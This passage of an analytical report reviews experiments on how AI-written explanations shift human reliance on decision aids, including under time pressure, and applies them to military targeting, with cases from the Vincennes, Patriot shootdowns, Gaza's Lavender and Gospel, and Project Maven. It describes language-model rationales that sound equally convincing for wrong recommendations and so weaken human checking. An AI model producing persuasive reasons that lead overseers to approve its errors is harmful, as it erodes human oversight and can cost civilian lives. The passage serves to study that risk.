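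Experts were as susceptible as other screeners. Boussioux told the Foster School of Business, in *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually agreed with them in the end. Screeners who clicked more while considering a factual objection overrode it more often, especially if they were given a rationale. Lane and colleagues interpret the extra clicking as scrutiny, though some screeners may have clicked more because they already disagreed with the objection.

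The researchers measured the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the verdicts of four human experts. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, AI recommendations with or without rationales improved on unaided screening, but the rationales added no further benefit. According to Heather Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales.

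The rationales changed which mistakes screeners made. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports fewer false positives (proposals screeners passed against the experts' verdict) and substantially more false negatives (proposals they wrongly failed). Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the rates, so one can't work out how many extra good proposals screeners failed because of the rationales for each extra bad one they stopped.

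Screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75% of the time with either kind of AI help, compared with 54% without it. If rationales increased agreement when GPT-4 rejected a proposal but hardly changed agreement overall, they may have reduced agreement when it passed one. That would be a general lean towards rejection as much as greater deference to AI. The researchers link this to people's tendency to give negative information more weight. Rejecting a proposal is also easier to defend than funding a bad one.

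This makes the result harder to apply to targeting, where the aid recommends action. If caution is easier to defend, a written case for a strike may persuade officers less than a written case for rejection persuaded the screeners. But in a unit whose superiors want more targets, approval may be easier to defend, and a ready-made rationale would then support it.

### Neutral wording was enough

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how much the writing style of an explanation matters. The team, which included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, recruited 320 people online. Half used a table of facts to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half used one to predict whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about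 67% to 76% of the time. In each task, three of the four groups also read GPT-4o's explanation for its prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

People followed the AI most when the reason was neutral, although the researchers had expected more persuasive reasons to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The exaggerated language of the extremely persuasive reasons seems to have put some people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People given reasons followed more of the AI's predictions, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so the extra agreement did not improve their accuracy.

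Participants also learnt after every decision whether they were right. Berger and colleagues had suggested that such feedback might make explanations useful, but 20 decisions with feedback were not enough to do so in this study. The extremely persuasive reasons slowed people down. The researchers started timing only after the whole text had appeared, so the full delay was longer than the recorded one.

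The reasons mostly restated facts already in the table. A student who studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class will probably pass. Pointing this out doesn't help the reader identify the exceptions, because it is equally true of a student with that record who failed.

### Asking a chatbot about drone alerts

An operator who can question the aid might do better than one who reads a fixed paragraph. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this with a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, checked 20 of its verdicts, 14 of which were right.

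One group saw only the verdicts. Another could open a dashboard of charts showing which signals had contributed to a verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask a chatbot questions, which it answered in prose using the same evidence. Participants recorded a decision before and after using their display. The researchers chose verdicts for which the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

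| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted switching: wrong first answer changed to a right verdict | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Unwarranted switching: right first answer changed to a wrong verdict | 43% | 71% | 89% |
| Decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Right verdicts accepted (H), estimated | 76% | 93% | 93% |
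| Wrong verdicts accepted (F), estimated | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Both displays led people to switch answers a little more often when they should have and much more often when they should not have. People who used the chatbot abandoned nearly nine in ten of their correct answers when the system contradicted them. They were 71% accurate, barely better than the 70% they would have achieved by accepting every verdict.

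The last two rows are calculated from the rates of agreement and accuracy, assuming that people either accepted or rejected each verdict. Judging by these rows, the dashboard seems to have done less harm than its switching rates alone would indicate. Although people with the dashboard abandoned more right answers, F stayed at about 70%, so others must have rejected wrong verdicts that they had accepted at first. Chatbot users accepted as many right verdicts as dashboard users, but more wrong ones.

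Participants rated the chatbot's explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the system about equally with either (4.23 against 4.20), so a survey alone would have favoured the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that coherent answers made people less inclined to inspect the underlying data. The difference between the two displays is uncertain, because each group had only 19 people, there were only six wrong verdicts, and the published tests compare all three groups together. There is stronger evidence that both displays led people to abandon right answers.

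### Reasons that fit right and wrong labels equally well

Sarkar (2024) argues that the reasons a language model gives are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that led to the output. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generated its verdicts and rationales in the same way, from patterns in its training data. If the verdict is wrong, the rationale will normally still support it.

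For example, the aid labels a lorry as a rocket launcher and writes that "the long cylindrical load and reinforced chassis are consistent with a mobile launch system". That description fits a lorry carrying pipes equally well. The explanation gives the analyst a reason to agree and something to put in the log, but checking it would not reveal the mistake.

A reason should raise an operator's confidence only if it is more likely to accompany a right recommendation than a wrong one. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a recommendation is right are four to one. If the aid writes equally convincing reasons for its right and wrong recommendations, the odds are still four to one after the operator reads the reason. An operator who assumes that convincing reasons are twice as common with right recommendations as with wrong ones will put the odds at eight to one, or about 89%.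 An operator who does this for every recommendation trusts the aid too much, even if each reason is factually correct.

Written explanations do not always have this effect. In the convoy experiment, RoboLeader's short reasons named a hazard that people could compare with their commander's messages. Specialists may also benefit from reasons that refer to features they know how to judge. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists examined images of melanomas and harmless moles. Detailed explanations specific to their field raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave none. The gain is small, but this is the right comparison for judging explanations because both groups had an AI's advice.

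### When the reason is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when the recommendation is right. The aid might correctly label a launcher but highlight a shadow instead of the launch tube. An analyst who notices this may reject a good recommendation, and one who doesn't may learn to look for shadows. When the recommendation is also wrong, a false reason can help the analyst catch the error. If the aid mistakes a pipe lorry for a launcher and cites a hinged launch mount, the analyst can look for the mount and see that it isn't there. A true remark about the lorry's long load would not have exposed the mistake.

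Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, separated the two kinds of error in an experiment on identifying birds. The 136 participants, ranging from novices to experts, first identified each bird alone and then saw an AI's answer with an explanation, either in words or as pictures of similar birds. Each participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations. The incorrect ones affected how people relied on the AI and how accurate their final answers were. Spitzer and colleagues argue that novices are at greater risk because experts can use their knowledge of habitats, migration and the differences between males and females to judge both the answer and the explanation.

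A study of skin conditions in *Nature Medicine* supports that view. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that in this study, wrong AI answers reduced lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% on their own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. When the AI was right, its answers helped them more with an explanation than without one. Lay participants often found plausible explanations convincing even when the researchers had deliberately made them poor, and became more confident in wrong answers.

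Primary care physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with answers alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. The explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could help a targeting cell if officers refer cases they doubt to someone else, but it does not by itself prevent a wrong approval.

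Faulty explanations can mislead even people with some training. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,855 diagnoses by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. A newly trained analyst may resemble these students more than the physicians, because knowing a field's vocabulary makes an explanation easier to follow before the analyst has the experience to dispute it.

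A reason that looks improper can also lead people to reject good advice. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. The participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than others. In the terms used for targeting aids, the explanations raised c (the tendency to reject) without raising d′ (the ability to tell good advice from bad). An armed force might still want officers to reject a target that an aid had picked for an improper reason, even if the target later proved genuine.

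### Matching the reasons to the user's trust

If written reasons mainly make people more willing to agree, an aid could show them only to people who agree too rarely. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried this in experiments partly funded by DARPA. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, each participant answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learnt the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

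Doctors' trust ratings predicted their next mistakes. When the AI contradicted them, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers then added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer whenever a person's trust was 4 or lower. In these cases, under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% across three versions of the experiment, and final accuracy improved by 10% to 19%. The sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates fell by 9% to 38%, so any increase in over-reliance was smaller than the drop in under-reliance. If these figures are percentage points, over-reliance must have risen in at least one version and fallen in at least one other, so the supporting sentences did not reliably keep people from following wrong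 advice.

Showing the same reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see reasons come across many misleading ones and stop believing them.

When a person's trust was above 8, the researchers added reasons why the AI might be wrong. For example, the AI might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis and then mention a symptom that could point to a different one. Over-reliance in these moments fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. These counter-arguments were also less useful when they appeared every time.

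In a final experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, which gave supporting reasons when trust was low and opposing reasons when trust was high. Each group had 30 people, and the results cover only problems where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

| | No added reasons | Reasons matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
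| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of the two error rates, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct decisions, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum of the error rates is a useful measure because it falls only when the gap between H and F widens. Here the gap grew from about 17 to 32 percentage points, so people got better at telling right advice from wrong advice.

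Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. People who saw a supporting reason had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and in a separate test, a 10-second pause with no reason shown reduced over-reliance when trust was high. The method also requires people to rate their trust honestly after every decision. When the researchers tried to infer trust from a person's earlier decisions and results, none of their formulas reliably detected when it was high or low.

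Giving a targeting aid the same rule would be risky. An officer may distrust an aid because it really is unreliable, and should not then be given more arguments in its favour. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing a person's trust with the AI's actual performance instead of using fixed thresholds. Armed forces could do this in exercises with known answers, but seldom in operations. Withholding reasons from officers with moderate trust would also conflict with Sullivan's argument that commanders need to know what a recommendation is based on. An aid could keep the evidence available to everyone and adapt only its added arguments to the officer's level of trust.

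### Doubts, alternatives and missing data

The success of counter-arguments at high trust shows that prose can help people resist wrong advice, but other attempts to present both sides have been less successful. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested an AI that offered evidence for and against each option without recommending one. People made no better decisions with it than with other kinds of AI help or none, and every group that received explanations was slower. One possible reason decisions did not improve is that the AI was not much better at the task than the participants. In the group without help, 44% outperformed it.

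*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used d′ and c to compare several designs among 290 people who were looking for themes and the words that supported them. One design gave a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, another let people explore alternatives to the recommendation, and a third offered evidence without a recommendation. The designs led to similar performance but different biases.

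Statements of uncertainty have a mixed record. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw a prediction's uncertainty as well as the prediction itself. They also cite work by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent disclaimer tended to make people's reliance on a language model more appropriate. The students in the Australian vehicle task, however, did not benefit from accurate confidence labels. A language model's expressions of doubt are useful only to the extent that it can predict its own errors. If "possibly" appears as often with right labels as with wrong ones, it makes operators more hesitant without helping them identify which labels to reject.

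A specific doubt is more useful than a general one because the operator can investigate it. An analyst who reads "This may be a pipe lorry, which would have no hinge at the rear" can settle the question by checking the rear for a hinge. An officer who reads "No imagery of this building since March" can ask for newer imagery before approving a strike. A note like that might also have exposed the errors in Chan's ship experiment, but none of these experiments tested statements about missing data. Such statements may be easier to get right than arguments, because software can generate them from a record of which sources it searched and when, without relying on a language model to judge its own answer.

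## Explanations under time pressure

An officer who reads that a targeting aid has no recent imagery of a building still needs time to request some. Most experiments on explanations put people under little time pressure. When people have to hurry, they tend to follow wrong advice more often. Fuller explanations still seem to help them accept correct advice, but there is little evidence that they help them catch errors. Having people make their own decision before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance, but it takes some extra time.

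### Treating aliens against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicine for sick aliens. Each alien had a few symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might be that brain fog causes low blood pressure, and another that tranquillisers treat an alien with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating. Two medicines could work, but the one that treated more symptoms earned full marks and the other earned half.

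An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained each choice by naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw this advice along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers on the screen or without. One timer allowed 60 seconds for each alien, and another allowed 20 seconds to reconsider an answer after seeing the advice. These limits were only recommendations, so participants could carry on after the time ran out and the numbers turned red.

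| | Score without / with timers | Time per alien without / with timers | Over-reliance without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 s / 44 s | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% / 74% | 76 s / 41 s | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 s / 55 s | 36% / 44% |

Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. Among people who saw the advice first, the timers raised it by 18 percentage points, even though the explanation was easy to check. Checking it could not expose every error, because the second-best medicine did work, and people had to search the other rules to find a better one. The reasons in Chan's ship experiment had a similar weakness, because they were true even when the recommendation was wrong.

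Deferring to the AI also made more sense under time pressure. People working alone scored 66% without timers and 51% with them, while the AI's recommendations would have scored 70% either way. This may be why over-reliance rose so much while people's scores with the AI hardly fell.

Every group saw the recommendation with its explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation made people more or less likely to follow bad advice. Over-reliance still rose under time pressure, even though the explanation was easy to check.

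In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, over-reliance was not significantly higher with timers (56%) than without (51%), probably because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. If officers do the same, habits they form in a rushed week could persist after the workload drops.

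People may feel no less sure of decisions they make in a hurry. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, time pressure raised the average score for reliance on the advice from 0.49 to 0.55. Participants' average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

With timers running, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice over-relied on it 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice first. Without timers, the gap was small and not significant. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the AI's answer acts as an anchor, pulling later judgments towards it. People move away from an anchor as they think, but stop sooner when hurried. Someone who has already worked through the rules starts from their own answer, and a disagreement with the AI gives them a reason to look again.

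Answering before seeing the AI's advice took about 14 seconds longer per alien. Over 100 aliens, the AI would recommend a wrong or second-best medicine 40 times. At the rates in the experiment, hurried people would follow about 24 of these recommendations if they saw the advice first and about 18 if they answered first. Answering first would therefore prevent six such errors and take an extra 23 minutes, or roughly four minutes per error prevented.

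Swaroop and colleagues think showing the advice first is the better compromise under time pressure, because it was faster and the scores were similar. That is reasonable when all mistakes are equally serious, but it is worth spending four more minutes to avoid attacking the wrong building.

Answering first can also lead people to reject good advice, as the Fort Sill researchers suspected. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after the effort of deciding alone. They also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which less time to form a first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, while less time to reconsider it usually made people rely on the AI less. An officer with ten seconds to reconsider may keep their first answer, even if the aid is right.

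Answering first does not always protect people from wrong advice either. Holbrook's volunteers answered first and still deferred to a robot's random opinions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. One group saw no explanation, another saw the influential words highlighted, and a third read reasons written by ChatGPT. For some reviews, participants earned their 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

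The written reasons raised accuracy compared with either alternative, a better result than in most other experiments with such reasons. Under the time limit, however, people who read them became significantly worse at both adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice. People who saw highlighted words also got worse at both, but less clearly.

Participants took about 30 seconds per review with no time limit and about 20 seconds with a 30-second limit. They hurried more than they needed to, and Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to rushing. A visible countdown may do harm even when it allows enough time.

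Armed forces could reserve the answer-first procedure for officers prone to over-reliance. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, people with this tendency scored 70% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they answered before seeing the advice, compared with 55% when they saw the advice first. The order made little difference to other people's accuracy. People's over-reliance in the first half of the session predicted their over-reliance in the second half, but personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. Test cases with known answers might therefore identify which officers would benefit.

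The procedure also requires something the analyst can judge without the aid. An analyst can study a vehicle in drone footage before the aid's label appears. If the aid found that vehicle by searching thousands of hours of footage, nobody can repeat the search first, but the analyst can still identify the vehicle before seeing the aid's label.

### Fuller reasons and shorter deadlines

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, varied both how much of its reasoning an aid showed and how long participants had to decide. Participants chose between uninhabited vehicles with the aid's advice, as in the Australian vehicle task described earlier, and had either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. The 12-second limit was a real constraint, since students in the earlier experiment averaged 11 or 12 seconds to reach a correct decision when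 they had up to 25.

With less time, participants used the advice less accurately and felt they were working harder. Seeing more of the aid's reasoning made them more accurate and raised their trust, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. Suppose hurrying lowers accuracy by six percentage points and seeing more reasoning raises it by five. Hurried people who saw more reasoning would then be only one point less accurate than unhurried people who didn't, but still six points less accurate than unhurried people who did.

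*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the gain came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and that participants also became more inclined to agree with the aid. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled this experiment with five others that used the vehicle task and similarly found that fuller reasoning increased acceptance of right advice but did not significantly change rejection of wrong advice. In a related experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, acceptance of right advice rose from 88% to 94%, and rejection of wrong advice again showed no significant overall change.

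These displays therefore probably affect hurried operators in much the same way as unhurried ones. They make correct recommendations easier to accept. This helps if the main problem is under-reliance, but it does not protect against the extra errors that a deadline causes.

Explanations may save time partly because people check the advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check an aid's advice with a calculator, for a small penalty. When mistakes had worse consequences for them, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. People who saw more of the aid's reasoning checked less and did not spend extra time on high-risk decisions. Their decisions were no more accurate, though a commander who measured only speed would consider the display an improvement.

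Higher stakes did not always make people more careful. When Haduong and Smith deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer, participants given either no explanation or written reasons became somewhat worse at resisting wrong advice. The penalty applied to every mistake, so it didn't show participants which reviews deserved more attention.

### What a 30-second limit would cut off

Rejecting a recommendation often takes longer than accepting one, so deadlines affect rejections more. In Chan's ship experiment, people who saw the aid's reasons took about 24 seconds on average to accept a right recommendation and about 33 seconds to reject a wrong one. A 30-second limit would therefore be more likely to cut off a rejection than an acceptance.

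If participants' average times followed a bell curve with the observed spread, roughly 60% of participants would have averaged more than 30 seconds for a correct rejection, compared with about 31% for a correct acceptance. The average decision of either kind took longer than the 20 seconds reported for approvals in Gaza.

Allowing enough time for rejections would add little to the total time. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong, and operators reject 240 of the wrong ones, about the same share as in Chan's experiment. Each correct rejection took 7.4 seconds longer with reasons than with the simplest display, so the reasons would add 240 × 7.4 seconds, or about half an hour. At the experiment's average times, all 1,000 decisions would take around eight hours.

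These averages come from civilians who had no deadline, so the calculation illustrates the point but doesn't prove it. Under a real time limit, people might read faster, skip the reasons or change how they decide. The averages also cover only successful rejections. When reasons were on the screen, people who wrongly accepted a recommendation took even longer, about 47 seconds, though few people made this mistake and their times varied greatly. Some may have been struggling with contradictory evidence, and more time alone might not have helped them.

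What happens when time runs out may matter as much as the time limit itself. If an undecided recommendation counts as approved, errors the operator had no time to catch are approved too. If it stays unapproved or goes to another officer, the deadline causes lost targets or delays instead. An armed force that considers a wrong strike worse than a missed one should leave undecided recommendations unapproved or pass them to another officer.

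A deadline can also make operators overlook targets that an aid failed to flag. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, overall accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Missed targets rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. Explanations attached to an aid's recommendations cannot help operators find a target if the aid makes no recommendation about it.

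### Short deadlines and heavy workloads

A heavy workload puts a different kind of pressure on operators than a time limit on each decision. An officer who has 200 recommendations to review in a shift, but no limit on each one, can spend ten minutes on a doubtful building and a few seconds on an obvious launcher. A limit of 30 seconds per recommendation prevents this, even on a day with only five recommendations. Operators may run out of time while checking an explanation if they have a deadline, and may not start checking it at all if they have a heavy workload.

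Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, studied how workload affected 30 people who controlled simulated drones while doing several tasks at once. An AI helped with one of the tasks by giving alerts and basic explanations. As workload rose, participants performed worse on that task and relied on the AI more, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer alerts, even though many were false.

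Participants' use of the explanations depended on the task's priority but not significantly on the workload. An operator who treats reviewing recommendations as secondary to flying a drone may therefore ignore the explanations even when the workload is light. Telling operators that the review comes first might increase their use of explanations more than shortening the queue would, though a shorter queue could still help them verify more alerts.

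Explanations can be most useful when people are busiest. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (Rovira, Cross and colleagues, 2014) tested an aid for quickly giving new tasks to surveillance aircraft and other intelligence assets. The researchers added information about the mission that might let operators judge whether the aid's advice was based on appropriate data. According to Chan, this information improved performance only when task demand was high.

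People with less to do could probably work out the context for themselves, so the display saved them little effort. Similarly, in the maze experiments, the highlighted route helped most when the maze was hard. Context may also be unusually useful because it can show that the aid has relied on the wrong data, which an account of its calculations may not reveal.

The result is hard to reconcile with the later vehicle experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues report that fuller reasoning did not offset the disadvantage of doing other tasks at the same time. The two displays contained different information, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have compared them under the same workload. Chan describes the benefit in the surveillance task as a general improvement in performance, which could mean that operators accepted more correct recommendations, rejected more wrong ones, or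 both.

Busy operators might prefer to open explanations only when they need them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the vehicle task by letting participants choose a simple or fuller display for each mission. Participants chose the fuller one on 41% of missions, although it appeared without delay. In one of the two experiments, almost a quarter of them never chose it. Participants chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

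Some people also seem better able to use explanations than others. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), fuller reasoning improved decisions only among people with a greater capacity to control their attention. If that capacity falls when officers handle several tasks at once, a display that works well in a quiet test room may help much less in a busy targeting cell. A force could reduce the load on officers by adding reviewers or sending each one fewer recommendations, but neither change would help if the screen still limits each decision to 30 seconds.

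## Targeting aids in use in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

No public record measures whether explanations have helped or misled operators in combat. Armed forces do not publish how many of an aid's recommendations their operators have rejected, how many of those were wrong, or what the screen showed at the time. Most public information about targeting aids in Gaza, Somalia and Iran comes from official statements, unnamed officers and counts of strikes and deaths. Operators' decisions are easier to follow in two older cases, the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries of 2003, because governments published inquiries into them.

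### Two crews that saw a threat

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of a crew rejecting a correct identification. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one. The crew therefore contradicted correct data, but they did not overrule a label identifying the aircraft as an airliner.

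The display may have contributed, because a crew member had to compare successive altitude readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later recommended displaying vital data so that a captain would not have to keep switching between screens. An upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol would have been quick to check and would have contradicted the crew's main fear, though a crew expecting an attack might still have ignored it.

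American Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew accepted this. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, they had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to act quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

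A list of the features that matched a missile would probably have made the Patriot crew more confident in the classification, since the Tornado's flight path did match. A note about missing information might have helped more. The aircraft had not answered the battery's identification signal, and the battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, so its crew knew less about other air traffic. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire a little longer.

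One crew trusted its system too little and the other too much, but both concluded that they were under attack. Fear may therefore make operators more likely to see a threat, whatever the aid indicates. Crews defending themselves need a display that shows the evidence against a threat as clearly as the evidence for it.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

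The officers said that early in the war the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score, and that it had approved the lists after a sample check found that about 10% of the names were wrong. If so, the reviewers could catch few errors, because checking a target's sex would not reveal that Lavender had mistaken a male civilian for a militant.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the six officers' account of what Lavender does. The two accounts of how analysts reviewed targets are easier to reconcile, because some officers may have barely followed the rule, and testimony from six officers cannot establish how the whole army behaved.

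Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. In 2023 the Israeli military said its goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such agreement is a poor measure of judgment because it rises both when the machine improves and when people stop checking.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect" and argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. They make this argument in a footnote, citing a 2024 news report, and say that the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper. Their argument is a reason to doubt that 20 seconds was typical, but it does not disprove the accounts of officers who described such reviews. Commanders could also have accepted a low confidence level while analysts reviewed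 the resulting names quickly.

The argument matters for explanations because the threshold a commander sets determines how many wrong names reach an operator. Suppose a strict threshold yields 1,000 names, 50 of them wrong, and a looser one yields 2,000, 300 of them wrong. Operators who accept 80% of wrong names would approve 40 errors under the strict threshold and 240 under the looser one. Explanations that halved that rate would still leave 120 errors under the looser threshold, three times as many as under the strict threshold without explanations.

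No public account describes in detail what reasons, if any, Lavender showed beside a name. If officers really had 20 seconds and were not required to look at the intelligence, even source data like those in the Israeli replica experiment would have made little difference.

### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes one of its detections during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a labourer named Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive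 press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

On this account, the aid correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the mistake was to treat them as a threat, and highlighting the vehicle's outline would not have revealed who was inside. The Australian trainees also had to make a decision that the label alone could not settle. To prevent the strike, a display would have had to show where the vehicle had come from or what its occupants had been doing, if anyone knew.

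The same investigation, published with the monitoring group Airwars, compares reported civilian harm in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) takes that date from journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

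| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, and the other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The investigation's main conclusion, that the figures do not support claims that Maven reduced civilian harm, is correct. The figures are weak evidence that Maven increased harm.

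A change in the rules is an obvious alternative explanation. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, who then headed American special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for targeting people "changed dramatically". The looser rules applied during the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Comparing only those nine months with the "after" period would partly separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven's arrival, but it would leave few strikes to compare.

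The casualty counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so Airwars may attribute another country's strike to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, based on the better-supported reports. The 104 deaths in the comparison exceed the lower figure, so the comparison probably includes weaker reports. The US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths.

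Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. American officials have seldom named any, although in 2024 a Central Command official said that computer vision had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The military later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. In Somalia, an American strike killed a mother and her daughter. A secret American inquiry blamed faulty intelligence and rushed targeting by a team that considered itself inexperienced, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The published account does not mention Maven. People also made such mistakes without an aid, so a list of AI-assisted strikes would have to be compared with a similar list of unassisted ones to show the aid's effect.

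### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

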